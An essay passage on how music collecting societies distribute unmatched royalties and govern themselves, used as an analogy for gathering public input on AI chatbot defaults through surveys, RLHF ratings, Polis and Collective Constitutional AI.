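Matching more recordings now brings diminishing returns. More than 95% of those still unmatched have earned less than a dollar each, and these average five or six cents. That is a good reason not to investigate every recording, but the total isn't trivial. Even if 200 million recordings were unmatched, those below a dollar would account for only about $10 million. Nearly all of the $328.2 million must come from the few that earned more, so those are the most worth pursuing.

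### Paying by market share

The MLC must hold unmatched and unclaimed money for at least three years. After that, the Act provides for a market-share distribution, which pays the money to owners the MLC has already identified, in proportion to what they already receive. According to *Market Share Distributions*, the MLC plans to start in April 2027 with the money left from January 2021, which is less than $7 million. It will calculate shares separately for each streaming service and type of subscription. Every song, or share of a song, that earned royalties in a given month will receive a proportional part of that month's remaining money, with interest.

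In an invented month on one service, three publishers' songs earn $1 million. The publishers keep records of very different quality:

| | Large publisher | Medium publisher | Small publisher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earned | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Proportion identified | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| Paid at first | $588,000 | $270,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of the $92,000 left over | $59,577 | $27,357 | $5,066 |
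| Final payment | $647,577 | $297,357 | $55,066 |
| Gain or loss | +$47,577 | −$2,643 | −$44,934 |

More than half of the leftover money came from the small publisher's songs, but the small publisher gets back only about a tenth of what it was missing. In general:

**final payment = amount earned × (publisher's own identification rate ÷ overall identification rate)**

The overall rate here is 90.8%, so publishers above it gain and those below it lose, regardless of size. A tiny publisher with perfect records would gain, while an owner the MLC hadn't identified at all would get nothing.

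Independent songwriters and publishers objected to the rule before the MLC had used it. In 2021, Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur* reported their argument that the major publishers would profit from other people's missing records, because the majors usually have both the largest market shares and the best systems for getting their songs matched. Publishers replied that the law allowed but did not require a distribution after three years. The MLC now says it must distribute the money eventually.

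The other replies are about the effort to find owners. The Copyright Office recommended waiting at least five years before distributing the inherited money, and the MLC will have spent six years looking for the owners of the 2021 royalties. Ahrend (2023) told Congress in *Questions for the Record* that the MLC lists unmatched recordings and unclaimed shares in a searchable database and does most of the matching itself instead of leaving it to owners.

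A long search helps. If searching raised the small publisher's identification rate from 50% to 80%, its loss would fall from about $45,000 to under $15,000. But the remaining error would still favour owners with good records, and a public list helps only songwriters who know it exists.

The MLC may already have data that could show how serious the problem is, because it knows who owned the $205 million it matched or paid late. If small publishers received a much larger share of that money than of the initial payments, the independents would have strong evidence that market share is the wrong way to estimate who owns the rest. Congress would still have to change the rule, because the Act requires the MLC to use market shares.

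### "Is not and cannot be known"

PRS for Music divides its unmatched money in much the same way, and Dave Rowntree, Blur's drummer, tried to bring a class action against it. According to Complete Music Update's *PRS defeats Rowntree black box class action at appeal*, Rowntree argued that songwriters' royalties go unmatched more often than publishers', partly because publishers can afford to check their statements. Sharing the unmatched money in the usual proportions would therefore give publishers some of what belonged to writers.

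In 2026 the Court of Appeal accepted that writers might well lose more royalties this way, but still rejected the claim. Lord Justice Miles held that the true distribution "is not and cannot be known", and that Rowntree had to offer a fairer alternative, which he hadn't done. Rowntree's lawyers had briefly suggested an equal payment to every member, then dropped the idea. The judge added that writers are not a single class, so an average difference between writers and publishers doesn't show that any particular writer loses out.

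This was a ruling on competition law, and the court was probably right that nobody could work out each writer's true share. Estimating the shares of broad groups is much easier. PRS stops matching by hand below £3, which makes sense for individual payments. But it could draw a random sample of unmatched uses, spend whatever it takes to trace them, and use the results to estimate how much of the whole pot belongs to writers and how much to publishers. Some uses would remain untraced even after a thorough search, and PRS would have to report how many.

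### Records that are complete but wrong

Unmatched money at least appears in the accounts as a balance that somebody has to explain, while money credited to the wrong party does not. In Ireland, Phonographic Performance Ireland (PPI) collects fees for record companies when businesses and broadcasters play recordings, and passes a share to Recorded Artists Actors Performers (RAAP), which pays more than 5,000 performers. RAAP sued PPI and the Irish state in 2016. According to The Currency's *Facing down the costly monster of discovery*, RAAP claims that PPI used various devices to divert performers' money to record labels.

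Part of the dispute has been about which performers are entitled to payment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Irish law could not exclude performers from outside the European Economic Area, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court rules on music royalties row* reported. The Irish High Court declared in 2021 that Ireland's Copyright Act failed to give all performers on publicly broadcast recordings a right to payment.

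The Irish Times' *Music royalties dispute affecting thousands of artists nears resolution* (2025) reports that PPI collected about €13.8 million in 2024, of which about €2.9 million went to performers. That 21% share doesn't by itself show that performers were underpaid, because record companies are also owed part of the money.

The High Court set aside eight weeks for the trial, starting on 27 October 2026, so RAAP's main allegations are still unproven. Early in the trial, the court heard that a database had listed an Abba singer as a vocalist on a song by the Irish country singer Daniel O'Donnell, according to The Irish Times' *Database ‘listed Abba singer as a vocalist on Daniel O’Donnell song’* (2026). If a society paid royalties based on that kind of record, the real vocalist could lose money without any of it showing up as unmatched.

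### Leaving people out of a survey

A developer that invites 10,000 people to take a survey, then reports the views of the 500 who answer, applies the market-share rule to opinions. Dropping the other 9,500 gives the same result as filling in each of their forms with the average answer of the 500.

The size of the error follows from simple algebra. If a fraction *p* of people answer, the true average is *p* times the mean of respondents plus (1 − p) times the mean of non-respondents. Subtracting this from the mean of respondents gives:

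**bias = (1 − p) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)**

This is Meng's identity rewritten to compare the two groups directly instead of using the correlation. It also applies to royalties. In the example above, the large publisher had 64.8% of the identified money but 13% of the unidentified money. The unidentified money was 9.2% of the total, so the bias is 9.2% of the 51.7-point gap between those shares, or about 4.8 points. On $1 million, that is the large publisher's gain of roughly $47,600.

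Surveys are usually missing far more information than the MLC is. If 70% of respondents support a proposed default but only 50% of non-respondents do, a survey with a 5% response rate overstates support by 0.95 × 20, or 19 points, because true support is 51%. Weighting by category still assumes that the non-respondents in each category would answer as the respondents did.

### How much a 5% response can show

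The developer doesn't know what the non-respondents think, but it can calculate what would follow if they all opposed the proposal or all supported it. Statisticians have studied surveys in this cautious way since at least 1954, and the economist Charles Manski began the formal analysis of such bounds in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). With 70% support among the 5% who answered, the possibilities are:

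| Assumption about the 95% who did not answer | True support |
|---|---:|
| None | 3.5% to 98.5% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support it | 32% to 70% |
| Their support is within 10 points of the respondents' | 60.5% to 79.5% |
| They are the same as the respondents | 70% |

With no assumptions, the range is 95 points wide, exactly the percentage of people who didn't answer.

Ordinary polls look almost as uncertain under this test. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) reanalyzes an American presidential poll with a response rate of 1.4%. The conventional estimate of support for Donald Trump was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about non-respondents, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of non-respondents supported Trump reduces the margin to 19.7 points.

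The poll still had some value, because the extreme cases, in which every non-respondent backed the same candidate, are very unlikely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out in its discussion of polling that the difficult part is deciding how large a difference between respondents and non-respondents is credible.

Working backwards from the decision can make this easier. In the survey above, the majority would disappear if support among non-respondents were below about 49%, which is 21 points lower than among respondents. Differences nearly that large happen. The Facebook vaccine survey was off by 17 points, and because it reached such a small fraction of American adults, its weighted respondents differed from everyone else by about the same amount.

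Other differences are small. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimated the effect of non-response on answers to a major American election survey. In one case, the corrected answers moved only modestly towards "gotten worse", even with an assumed non-response rate of 65%. A developer can't know in advance whether non-response will have a large or small effect on the answers to its question.

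### Raters without settled views

Blank forms are obviously missing information, but *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many completed forms are missing it too, because the rater had no settled view to report. Political scientists have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question at different times. People with no settled view often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

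Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, where some participants had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 44 cases in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same, they judged that 25 showed no real preference. In one of these, a person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

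Another 14 looked like preferences people had made up on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers had selected these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the breakdown doesn't show how common each problem is.

People's ratings can also change with a prompt's wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 100 people rated three prompts, each in two wordings with the same meaning, and about 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

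These errors don't simply cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be due to the scale, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better model.

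Removing them also brings back the market-share rule, because the average of the remaining raters replaces their judgements. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it beforehand. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers another possibility, that a rater's state changes during the work and affects the labels.

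A better approach is to let people say they have no preference, and to report how many do. Adding a "don't know" option can change survey results greatly. Repeating a few questions would show which topics produce unstable answers, but it wouldn't reveal when raters consistently understand a question differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may give stable answers, and the developer would need to interview them to discover the difference.

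Many judgements are probably sound, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, especially when one answer is clearly better than the other. The problem is likely to be worst for unfamiliar questions about values.

### Alternatives to filling in the blanks

The best remedy for missing answers is to get some of them. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed following up a random subsample of non-respondents, a method that *On Improvement in Estimating Population Parameter(s) Using Auxiliary Information* (2013) sets out. The estimate is:

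**(share who answered at first × their mean) + (share who did not × mean of the follow-up sample)**

In the survey of 10,000, the developer could choose 400 of the 9,500 non-respondents at random, then phone them, visit them or pay them properly for their time. If all 400 answered and half supported the proposal, estimated support among all 10,000 would be 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 50%, or 51%, with a margin of error of about five points. Paying all 400 people $50 each would cost $20,000.

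*A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023) acknowledges that the method assumes everyone in the follow-up answers, but some people will refuse again. If only 300 of the 400 replied, again evenly divided, the worst-case range would be 39% to 63%, before allowing for sampling error. That still doesn't establish a majority, but it is much narrower than 3.5% to 98.5%.

Publishing such ranges takes almost no extra work. A range's width shows how much of a precise-looking result comes from assumptions, though *Bounding MrP* (2026), which applies a similar approach to estimates of local opinion, suggests that political scientists may neglect bounds because they seem too wide to be informative. Sometimes one end of the range is enough. For example, a developer that will drop any proposal opposed by more than a quarter of people needs only the highest plausible figure for opposition.

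A developer can also keep a default open for revision, much as the MLC holds money for owners it hasn't found. Money can sit in an account earning interest, but a chatbot has to answer people today, so even a provisional default affects them, and businesses may build products around it. The developer could still keep the original answers, list the groups it failed to reach, and run the analysis again when it has heard from them. It should set the review date when it adopts the default, since staff will always have newer problems to deal with.

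Reserved seats on a panel suit groups that the organiser already knows are missing, such as people who can't read English or the older French participants whom Meta's researchers struggled to recruit. If nobody from the group accepts, the organiser should leave the seat empty and say so, because giving it to another willing volunteer would be like distributing unclaimed royalties by market share. An advocacy organisation may be able to fill the seat quickly with a knowledgeable person, but a random draw within the group is less likely to favour someone who already has a platform.

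One panel member can raise a problem that the others have overlooked, but can't show how common it is. Reserved seats also don't help a group that nobody thought to list. But a random follow-up of non-respondents has some chance of finding that group's members.

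## One licence for all works, one set of defaults for all users

A developer that heard from everyone would still have to turn their different wishes into one set of defaults. Collecting societies also sell a single product to customers with different tastes, but they can divide the proceeds among their members in any proportion they choose.

### What a blanket licence saves and what it hides

In 1969 the television network CBS asked ASCAP and BMI for a licence under which it would pay only for the music it used. Neither offered such licences, and CBS sued, arguing that songwriters who sold their work together at one price were illegally fixing prices. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) that a blanket licence is not automatically illegal. It sent the case back to the appeals court, which upheld the licence in 1980.

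Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, pointed to the thousands of users, thousands of owners and millions of songs involved. Most users want to play music at short notice without the risk of a lawsuit. The trial court had found that buying rights individually would take CBS 4,000 to 8,000 transactions a year. Even CBS accepted that the cost of doing so would be prohibitive for radio stations, nightclubs and restaurants. With a flat fee, nobody has to check whether a customer has used more music than it paid for. White concluded that a blanket licence is partly a different product from the songs it covers, since no songwriter alone could sell immediate access to all of them.

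In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens was more concerned about the lack of prices for individual songs. CBS paid a percentage of its advertising revenue, so playing the biggest hit in prime time cost the network no more than putting an unknown song behind a soap opera scene. The network had no reason to look for cheaper music, and an unknown writer couldn't offer a discount to get a first chance. Stevens thought this tended to favour established composers.

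The societies find out what many of their customers play, and White noted that popular songs earn their writers more. But a play count is a poor measure of value when an extra play costs the customer nothing. Suppose a bar would pay $20 a night for a song that its regulars come to sing, and five cents for one that fills a silence. If the bar plays each once a night, both songs would get the same credit, even if the society recorded every play.

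A chatbot subscription hides preferences in a similar way. One price covers a model that writes code, drafts letters and handles political questions in a particular way. Someone who dislikes its political defaults but needs the code will keep paying, and the developer's revenue will look the same as if she were content. The bundle also saves her effort, since few people want to go through dozens of settings before asking a question. But a default is weaker evidence of what people want than a bar's choice of songs, because it applies when the user has chosen nothing.

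### Why strong members leave

Collective licensing is less attractive to a publisher large enough to negotiate for itself than to songwriters who could never sell their rights alone. In the early 2010s three major publishers, EMI, Sony/ATV and Universal, withdrew from ASCAP the right to license their songs to online services. ASCAP kept the right to license them to radio and television stations, bars and restaurants, which would have been harder to license individually. ASCAP told the Copyright Office in 2014 that its members doubted it was getting a fair price online. Some publishers also wanted to set their own terms and to sell performance rights together with other rights, which ASCAP's consent decree didn't allow it to do.

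They had a lot of money at stake. In 2014 the court that settles ASCAP's fee disputes ruled that Pandora, an internet radio service, should pay ASCAP 1.85% of its revenue. ASCAP argued that publishers' direct deals supported rates of up to 3%, but the judge rejected those deals as benchmarks. A publisher might get a higher rate because its songs are worth more, or because a service can't operate without such a large catalogue, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

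Publishers also tried to withdraw online rights from BMI, but in 2013 the courts supervising the two societies ruled against partial withdrawals. Pandora's ASCAP licence would still cover the withdrawn songs, while BMI could no longer license them to Pandora or any other applicant. Publishers therefore had to either stay in completely or leave. ASCAP warned that some of its largest publishers might leave, but it had a reason to stress the danger because it wanted the rules changed.

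Some prominent songwriters found another way out by joining GMR, which the music executive Irving Azoff launched in 2013. The consent decrees require ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who applies, but GMR can refuse a customer who won't pay its price.

The argument for letting members leave is that a society that could lose its best-known writers has a reason to control its costs and bargain harder with customers. New societies can also serve writers whom the old ones neglect, as BMI did in the 1940s. Direct deals also produce some of the price information that Stevens found missing.

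But when some members leave, those who stay can lose money. For example, a society might collect $100 million and spend $10 million, of which $6 million goes on computers and staff that it needs whatever its size. If members who earn 40% of the money leave, income falls to $60 million but costs fall only to $8.4 million. Costs rise from 10% of income to 14%, so the remaining members lose another four cents of every dollar their songs bring in, even if those songs are as popular as before. They may lose more if customers find the smaller repertory easier to do without.

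Customers face extra costs too. For decades an American business that wanted to play any song it liked needed three licences. Complete Music Update reports that it now needs five, because GMR and then, in 2019, AllTrack, a society aimed mainly at independent artists, entered the market. Co-writing makes this worse, because if each society licenses only its own members' shares, one co-writer leaving a society can force a customer to buy another licence. ASCAP's *Public Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2015) reported that nine of the ten works most played on Pandora in 2014 had at least three co-owners, some with a share as small as 1.25%.

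ASCAP and BMI reply that businesses can avoid a particular society's songs. That is realistic for a broadcaster with a music database, but much less so for a bar with a cover band. Brazil has a neater arrangement, in which songwriters can choose among several societies but one central body sells a licence for everything. Societies still compete for members, and a bar deals with only one seller.

### Groups that go straight to the developer

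An organised group can similarly bypass a public consultation by lobbying an AI developer directly. A large customer, a government or a trade association may know whom to call, and may have a contract to offer or withhold. Such lobbying isn't always bad. A charity for blind people could explain in an hour what is wrong with a chatbot's picture descriptions, which a survey of the general public might never reveal.

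However, the comparison with music makes direct lobbying look more troubling. A publisher that leaves a society takes its songs with it and gives up its share of the society's money. A group that lobbies a developer can still have its members fill in the survey, so it gets two chances to influence the same decision. If the lobbying succeeds, the new default also applies to everyone who only filled in the survey.

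The public process may get worse as a result. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, state schools lose the people most likely to fight for improvements. Groups that can talk to a developer privately likewise have little reason to complain that its survey is badly designed.

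### Money can be split, but a default can't

A collecting society with $1 million to distribute can give 90% to one group of members and 10% to another, or change the split to 89% and 11% after a dispute. A songwriter with a thousandth of the plays can receive $1,000. If the board later decides it underpaid her, it can send her another cheque.

A shared default applies the same rule to everyone. If nine-tenths of people want a chatbot to argue political cases on request and a tenth want it to refuse, the developer can't divide the rule between them in proportion. Making the chatbot refuse one request in ten at random would satisfy hardly anyone. Proportional payment therefore has no exact counterpart in shared defaults, which is the main limit of the comparison between collecting societies and public input.

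Developers could get closer to proportionality by settling many defaults together. If they had 20 equally important defaults to settle, a group making up a tenth of the population might get its way on two. This works well if the group cares most about defaults that matter less to everyone else. It does little to help people who care about only one default and lose on it.

Another approach is to give groups a veto in proportion to their size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) applies an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, the proportional veto core, to the choice of one statement on behalf of a whole group. A coalition can block a statement if the following condition holds:

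**coalition's share of the people + share of the alternatives that all its members prefer to the statement ≥ 100%**

A coalition of 30% of the population can therefore block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. A coalition of 10% must prefer the same 90%. With 20 possible wordings of a default, a tenth of the population could rule out the two it liked least if its members agreed on which two.

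This resembles proportional payment in that a group's power grows steadily with its size. No software has to decide who belongs to which group. But a small group can only block the outcomes it finds worst, not choose the one it wants, and people who dislike the result for different reasons may not be able to block anything.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to turn many people's votes into one set of rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. This practical decision excluded many people who might be affected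 by AI without taking any interest in it.

Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed or rewrote duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements. For instance, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so.

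They scored each of the 275 statements by group-informed consensus, Polis's breadth rule, and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic already used. Matching that number kept the two documents comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. It also meant that the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

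About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and included a principle that responses should be adaptable to people with disabilities. A rule that rewards broad agreement can therefore protect a minority's interests, as long as enough other people support them.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

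| Test | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models and slightly preferred the company's model on harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-constitution model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's model declined to answer.

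The public-constitution model's answers to political survey questions were two to three points less like those of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. The researchers think this is because it refused more often to give an opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. If they are right, people can want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, so comparing its answers with the public's won't show whether it behaves as the public wants.

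The study didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. It didn't break down the votes by demographic group either, partly to protect privacy, so it can't show which groups' proposals were most likely to fail. It also didn't specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles. Participants agreed on most statements, but many were as general as "AI should be respectful", and people who agree on that may still disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful.

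### How the consensus score works

Polis calculates group-informed consensus by multiplying together each opinion group's rate of agreement, which is the share of its voters who agree. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Polis also adds one to the number who agree and two to the number of votes, so that a statement with no votes gets a rate of 50%. The examples here leave out that small adjustment.

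An example shows how much power the rule gives a smaller group:

| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Second | 65% | 60% | 64.5% | 0.39 |

The first statement wins an ordinary vote, but the second wins under the product rule. The large group alone can't make the first statement win under that rule, because even if all 900 people agreed with it, its score would rise only to 0.20. If 24 more people in the small group agreed, its score would reach 0.40 and it would win.

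The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, intended this, and its *Group Informed Consensus* describes the aim as countering a "tyranny of the majority".

In the 2023 study, the software found two groups. The paper lists them as 708 and 386 people, 92 more in total than the number of participants it reports, but one group was clearly much larger. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach that score with about 85% agreement in both, or with 72% in one and unanimity in the other.

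The same cut-off becomes much stricter when the software finds more groups. With five groups, a statement would need about 94% agreement in each.

### Minorities too small to form a group

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software sorts people:

1. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
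2. It fills each remaining blank with the average vote on that statement.
3. It places people on a two-dimensional map, so that those who vote alike tend to be close together.
4. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five groups, then chooses the number that separates people most clearly.

The second step resembles a market-share distribution, because the people who voted on a statement determine what the software assumes about those who didn't. The fourth step limits how many viewpoints can have a group of their own. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that this step also has no option for a single group. Even a crowd with no real division will therefore normally be split in two.

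A minority that is too small or too scattered to form a group has to share one with other people. For example, 30 people out of 1,000 might all oppose a statement that 90% of everyone else supports. If the software spreads them evenly across two groups, their votes have hardly any effect. Agreement falls to about 87% in each group and the score is 0.76, enough for a place in the 2023 constitution. If the software puts the 30 in a third group of their own, the score falls almost to zero, so the same votes amount to a veto.

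A larger minority isn't necessarily better protected. Polis uses k-means, a standard method that groups people so as to keep them close to their group's centre. *Check, Please* (2026) gives an example in which k-means assigns one centre to a compact group and two to a more spread-out group half its size. Under the product rule, the smaller group would have two chances to block a statement and the larger group only one.

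*Opinion Groups*, from the Polis team at the Computational Democracy Project, acknowledges that there is no one right way to find groups and describes k-means as limited but relatively predictable and easy to interpret. Those are good reasons to use it to show participants a map of their opinions. If the groups help decide a chatbot's rules, the organiser should also try other reasonable groupings and publish the statements that pass under some but not others, so that people can argue about them directly.

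### Ways round a single rule

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by not applying the same rule to everyone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways to do this. A model can present a range of reasonable views in one answer, adopt a perspective someone asks for, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

Settings suit choices that affect only the user, but many people never open a settings menu. Suppose half of users like the default and a tenth of the others change it. Then 55% get what they want, and the other 45% keep a default that reflects somebody else's preference. The developer has to choose the default and decide which settings to allow.

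A developer could also set several defaults, perhaps for different countries or for schools and workplaces. In two regions of equal population, for example, 80% of people in the first and 30% in the second might prefer default A to default B. Using A everywhere would then suit 55% of people, while using A in the first region and B in the second would suit 75%. But somebody has to draw the boundaries, and a minority spread evenly across both regions, as diffuse stakeholders often are, won't get its preferred default in either.

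A third option is to keep one constitution but choose its statements proportionally, so that some of them represent large enough minorities. The rules that Hafid and colleagues compared for reports on public deliberations could do this. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) found that when people fall into a few like-minded groups, a selection that guarantees representation can do nearly as well on whatever else the organiser wants, such as popularity. It can do much worse when opinions don't divide so clearly into groups.

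*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes selecting a few people from a large simulated population for each prompt, so that their views proportionally represent the whole population on the question at hand. This could bring in people whose views are distinctive on only one topic, if the simulations are accurate, but simulations of small groups often aren't.

A proportional set of statements doesn't settle what the model should do when two of them conflict. In a written answer, the model can often describe both positions and let the reader decide. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that pluralism becomes harder once AI systems do more than answer isolated prompts. Its open questions include when steering is legitimate and which positions are reasonable. If a campaign asks an agent to write and send 10,000 misleading leaflets, the agent can't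 satisfy both the people who approve and the people who object.

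## Who decides what happens to the input

When people want incompatible things from a shared default, the result depends on who decides. Collecting societies face the same problem with their distribution rules and have divided the power to set those rules in very different ways.

### Seats and votes

ASCAP's elected board of 12 writers and 12 publishers sets the rules on membership and payment. Even if all 12 publishers wanted a new payment rule, they would need at least one writer's vote to pass it.

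Congress chose a different balance for the board of the MLC, which licenses streaming services to copy songs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *MLC and DLC Contact Information, Boards of Directors, and Committees* lists ten publishers and four songwriters as voting members. Three more members, from a publishers' association, a songwriters' association and the streaming services, can speak but not vote.

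| | Writers' seats | Publishers' seats | Writers' votes that united publishers need for a majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASCAP board | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| MLC board | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| GEMA supervisory board | 10 | 5 | 3 |

At GEMA in Germany, the general assembly decides the distribution rules. Composers, lyricists and publishers vote separately there, and a change has to pass in all three groups. But most members have no vote of their own. To become a full member, a composer or lyricist has to earn at least €30,000 from GEMA over five consecutive years. Everyone else elects delegates. Around 2010 the classes compared roughly like this:

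| | Full members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members | About 5% | About 95% |
| Share of payments to members | Nearly two-thirds | A little over one-third |
| Votes in the assembly | One each, more than 3,000 in all | A few dozen delegates |

The main argument for giving full members more say is that they earned on average more than 30 times as much as the others. A bad rule could wipe out the income of a composer who lives on her royalties, but it would cost almost nothing to someone who once wrote a song for a friend's wedding. With equal votes, tens of thousands of occasional writers could also move money from popular works to rarely played ones.

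The system's weakness is that its voters also help decide who earns enough to vote. GEMA's old PRO procedure reduced payments to local bands that played their own songs. If the procedure held a songwriter's earnings below €30,000, she had no vote of her own on whether to keep it. An AI developer that listened mainly to its biggest customers would run a similar risk, because the developer's defaults affect who becomes a big customer.

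Giving writers and publishers equal numbers of board seats doesn't solve this either. A board of 12 successful writers and 12 publishers may include nobody who plays in small bars.

### The complaints about the MLC

The law requires the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, to review the MLC's appointment every five years. During the first review, the Songwriters Guild of America (2024) and two other creators' groups said they would support the MLC only if it made changes. They called the four songwriters on its board "virtually powerless" and said that, to their knowledge, creators held at least half the board seats at every comparable society in the world.

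They also objected to a conflict of interest, because some of the large publishers that would receive most of the unclaimed money sit on the board.

The Guild went further and said that the ten publisher seats give control to the three biggest companies, Sony, Universal and Warner. Those companies hold only three of the 14 votes, so they would need five more for a majority. They might well get those votes on unclaimed money, because any publisher with good records gains when it is distributed by market share. The complaint about publishers as a group is therefore stronger than the one about the three companies.

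Another complaint, from the Guild, is that if the four songwriters on the MLC's board split evenly over a new songwriter member, the bylaws let the full board decide, which would let publishers choose. This may be out of date, because the Copyright Office now describes a process in which only songwriters select candidates for those seats. The MLC must also show that it consulted a broad range of songwriters, and the Librarian of Congress makes the appointment.

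Songwriters and publishers each have five seats on the MLC's committee on unclaimed royalties, but that committee can only advise. The Artist Rights Institute (2025) asked the MLC to publish its committees' recommendations and explain what happens to them, including whether the board acts on them.

Streaming services also wanted changes. Their trade body, DIMA (2024), proposed an outside review of the MLC's governance, overseen by one publisher, one songwriter and one representative of the services. It argued that Congress had given publishers a majority so that they could help match songs to owners, and that the MLC should be neutral. The publishers' association replied that the law didn't require neutrality. The MLC had sued Spotify over unpaid royalties a month before DIMA's proposal, so DIMA had its own reason to want a less assertive MLC.

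The Register continued the MLC's appointment in June 2026, nearly two and a half years after the review began. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) had received over sixty comments, most of which strongly endorsed the MLC and its counterpart for the streaming services. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation* reports that the Office called the administration of the blanket licence "a great success". The Office also recommended better database tools, more data on match rates and more openness about investments.

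None of those recommendations would change the board. The Register can keep the MLC or appoint another body, but can't alter the MLC's governance structure (MLC, 2026). Songwriters who wanted more seats would have to persuade Congress.

Replacing the MLC would also be difficult, because a rival needs support from copyright owners representing most of the market. The Guild says the three biggest publishers administer more than two-thirds of the world's songs. If their American share is similar, no rival could qualify without backing from at least one of them. The MLC had paid out nearly $4 billion by 2026, and the review can still expose poor performance. But the review gives small songwriters little power over an organisation that performs well for publishers and less well for them.

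### When an intermediary takes a share

Publishers may take part of a writer's money as well as some of the votes. Two European rulings addressed when a collecting society can give publishers a share of that money.

The Belgian society Reprobel collected fees on machines used to copy printed works, and Belgian law gave half of the money to publishers. Hewlett-Packard, which sold printers, challenged the fees. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the fees were meant to compensate holders of the reproduction right for the harm copying does to them, and that EU law didn't include publishers among those holders. A country therefore couldn't give publishers part of the authors' compensation if the publishers had no obligation to let authors benefit from it, even indirectly.

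In Germany, the academic author Martin Vogel sued VG Wort, the society for writers of texts, over its practice of paying publishers a flat share of up to half its income. The Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in April 2016 because VG Wort held the money in trust for the people whose rights had earned it. A publisher could therefore receive a share only if it held such a right itself, for instance because the author had assigned it a claim. VG Wort had to ask publishers to return several years' payments. Later that year, a Berlin appeal court applied similar reasoning to GEMA in a case brought by two musicians.

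Publishers had a reasonable counterargument. They pay for editing and production, and copying can reduce their sales. Small publishers had also budgeted around money they had received for decades, and some said repaying it could put them out of business.

Legislators mostly restored the payments, on different terms:

- Belgium created a separate right to compensation for publishers, so that their money would no longer come out of the authors' share.
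- Germany changed its law in December 2016 to let authors agree to give their publishers a share, provided they did so after publication or when registering the work with the society.
- The EU's 2019 copyright directive allowed countries to treat an author's transfer or licence of rights to a publisher as a sufficient basis for sharing the compensation.
- Germany used that option in 2021, but gave authors at least two-thirds unless the society's rules say otherwise.

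The 2016 German rule protected authors best, because they could each decide after signing the contract, when refusing was less likely to cost them the deal. The later rule is simpler to run and gives publishers more certainty, but an author who never considers whether to share the money shares it by default.

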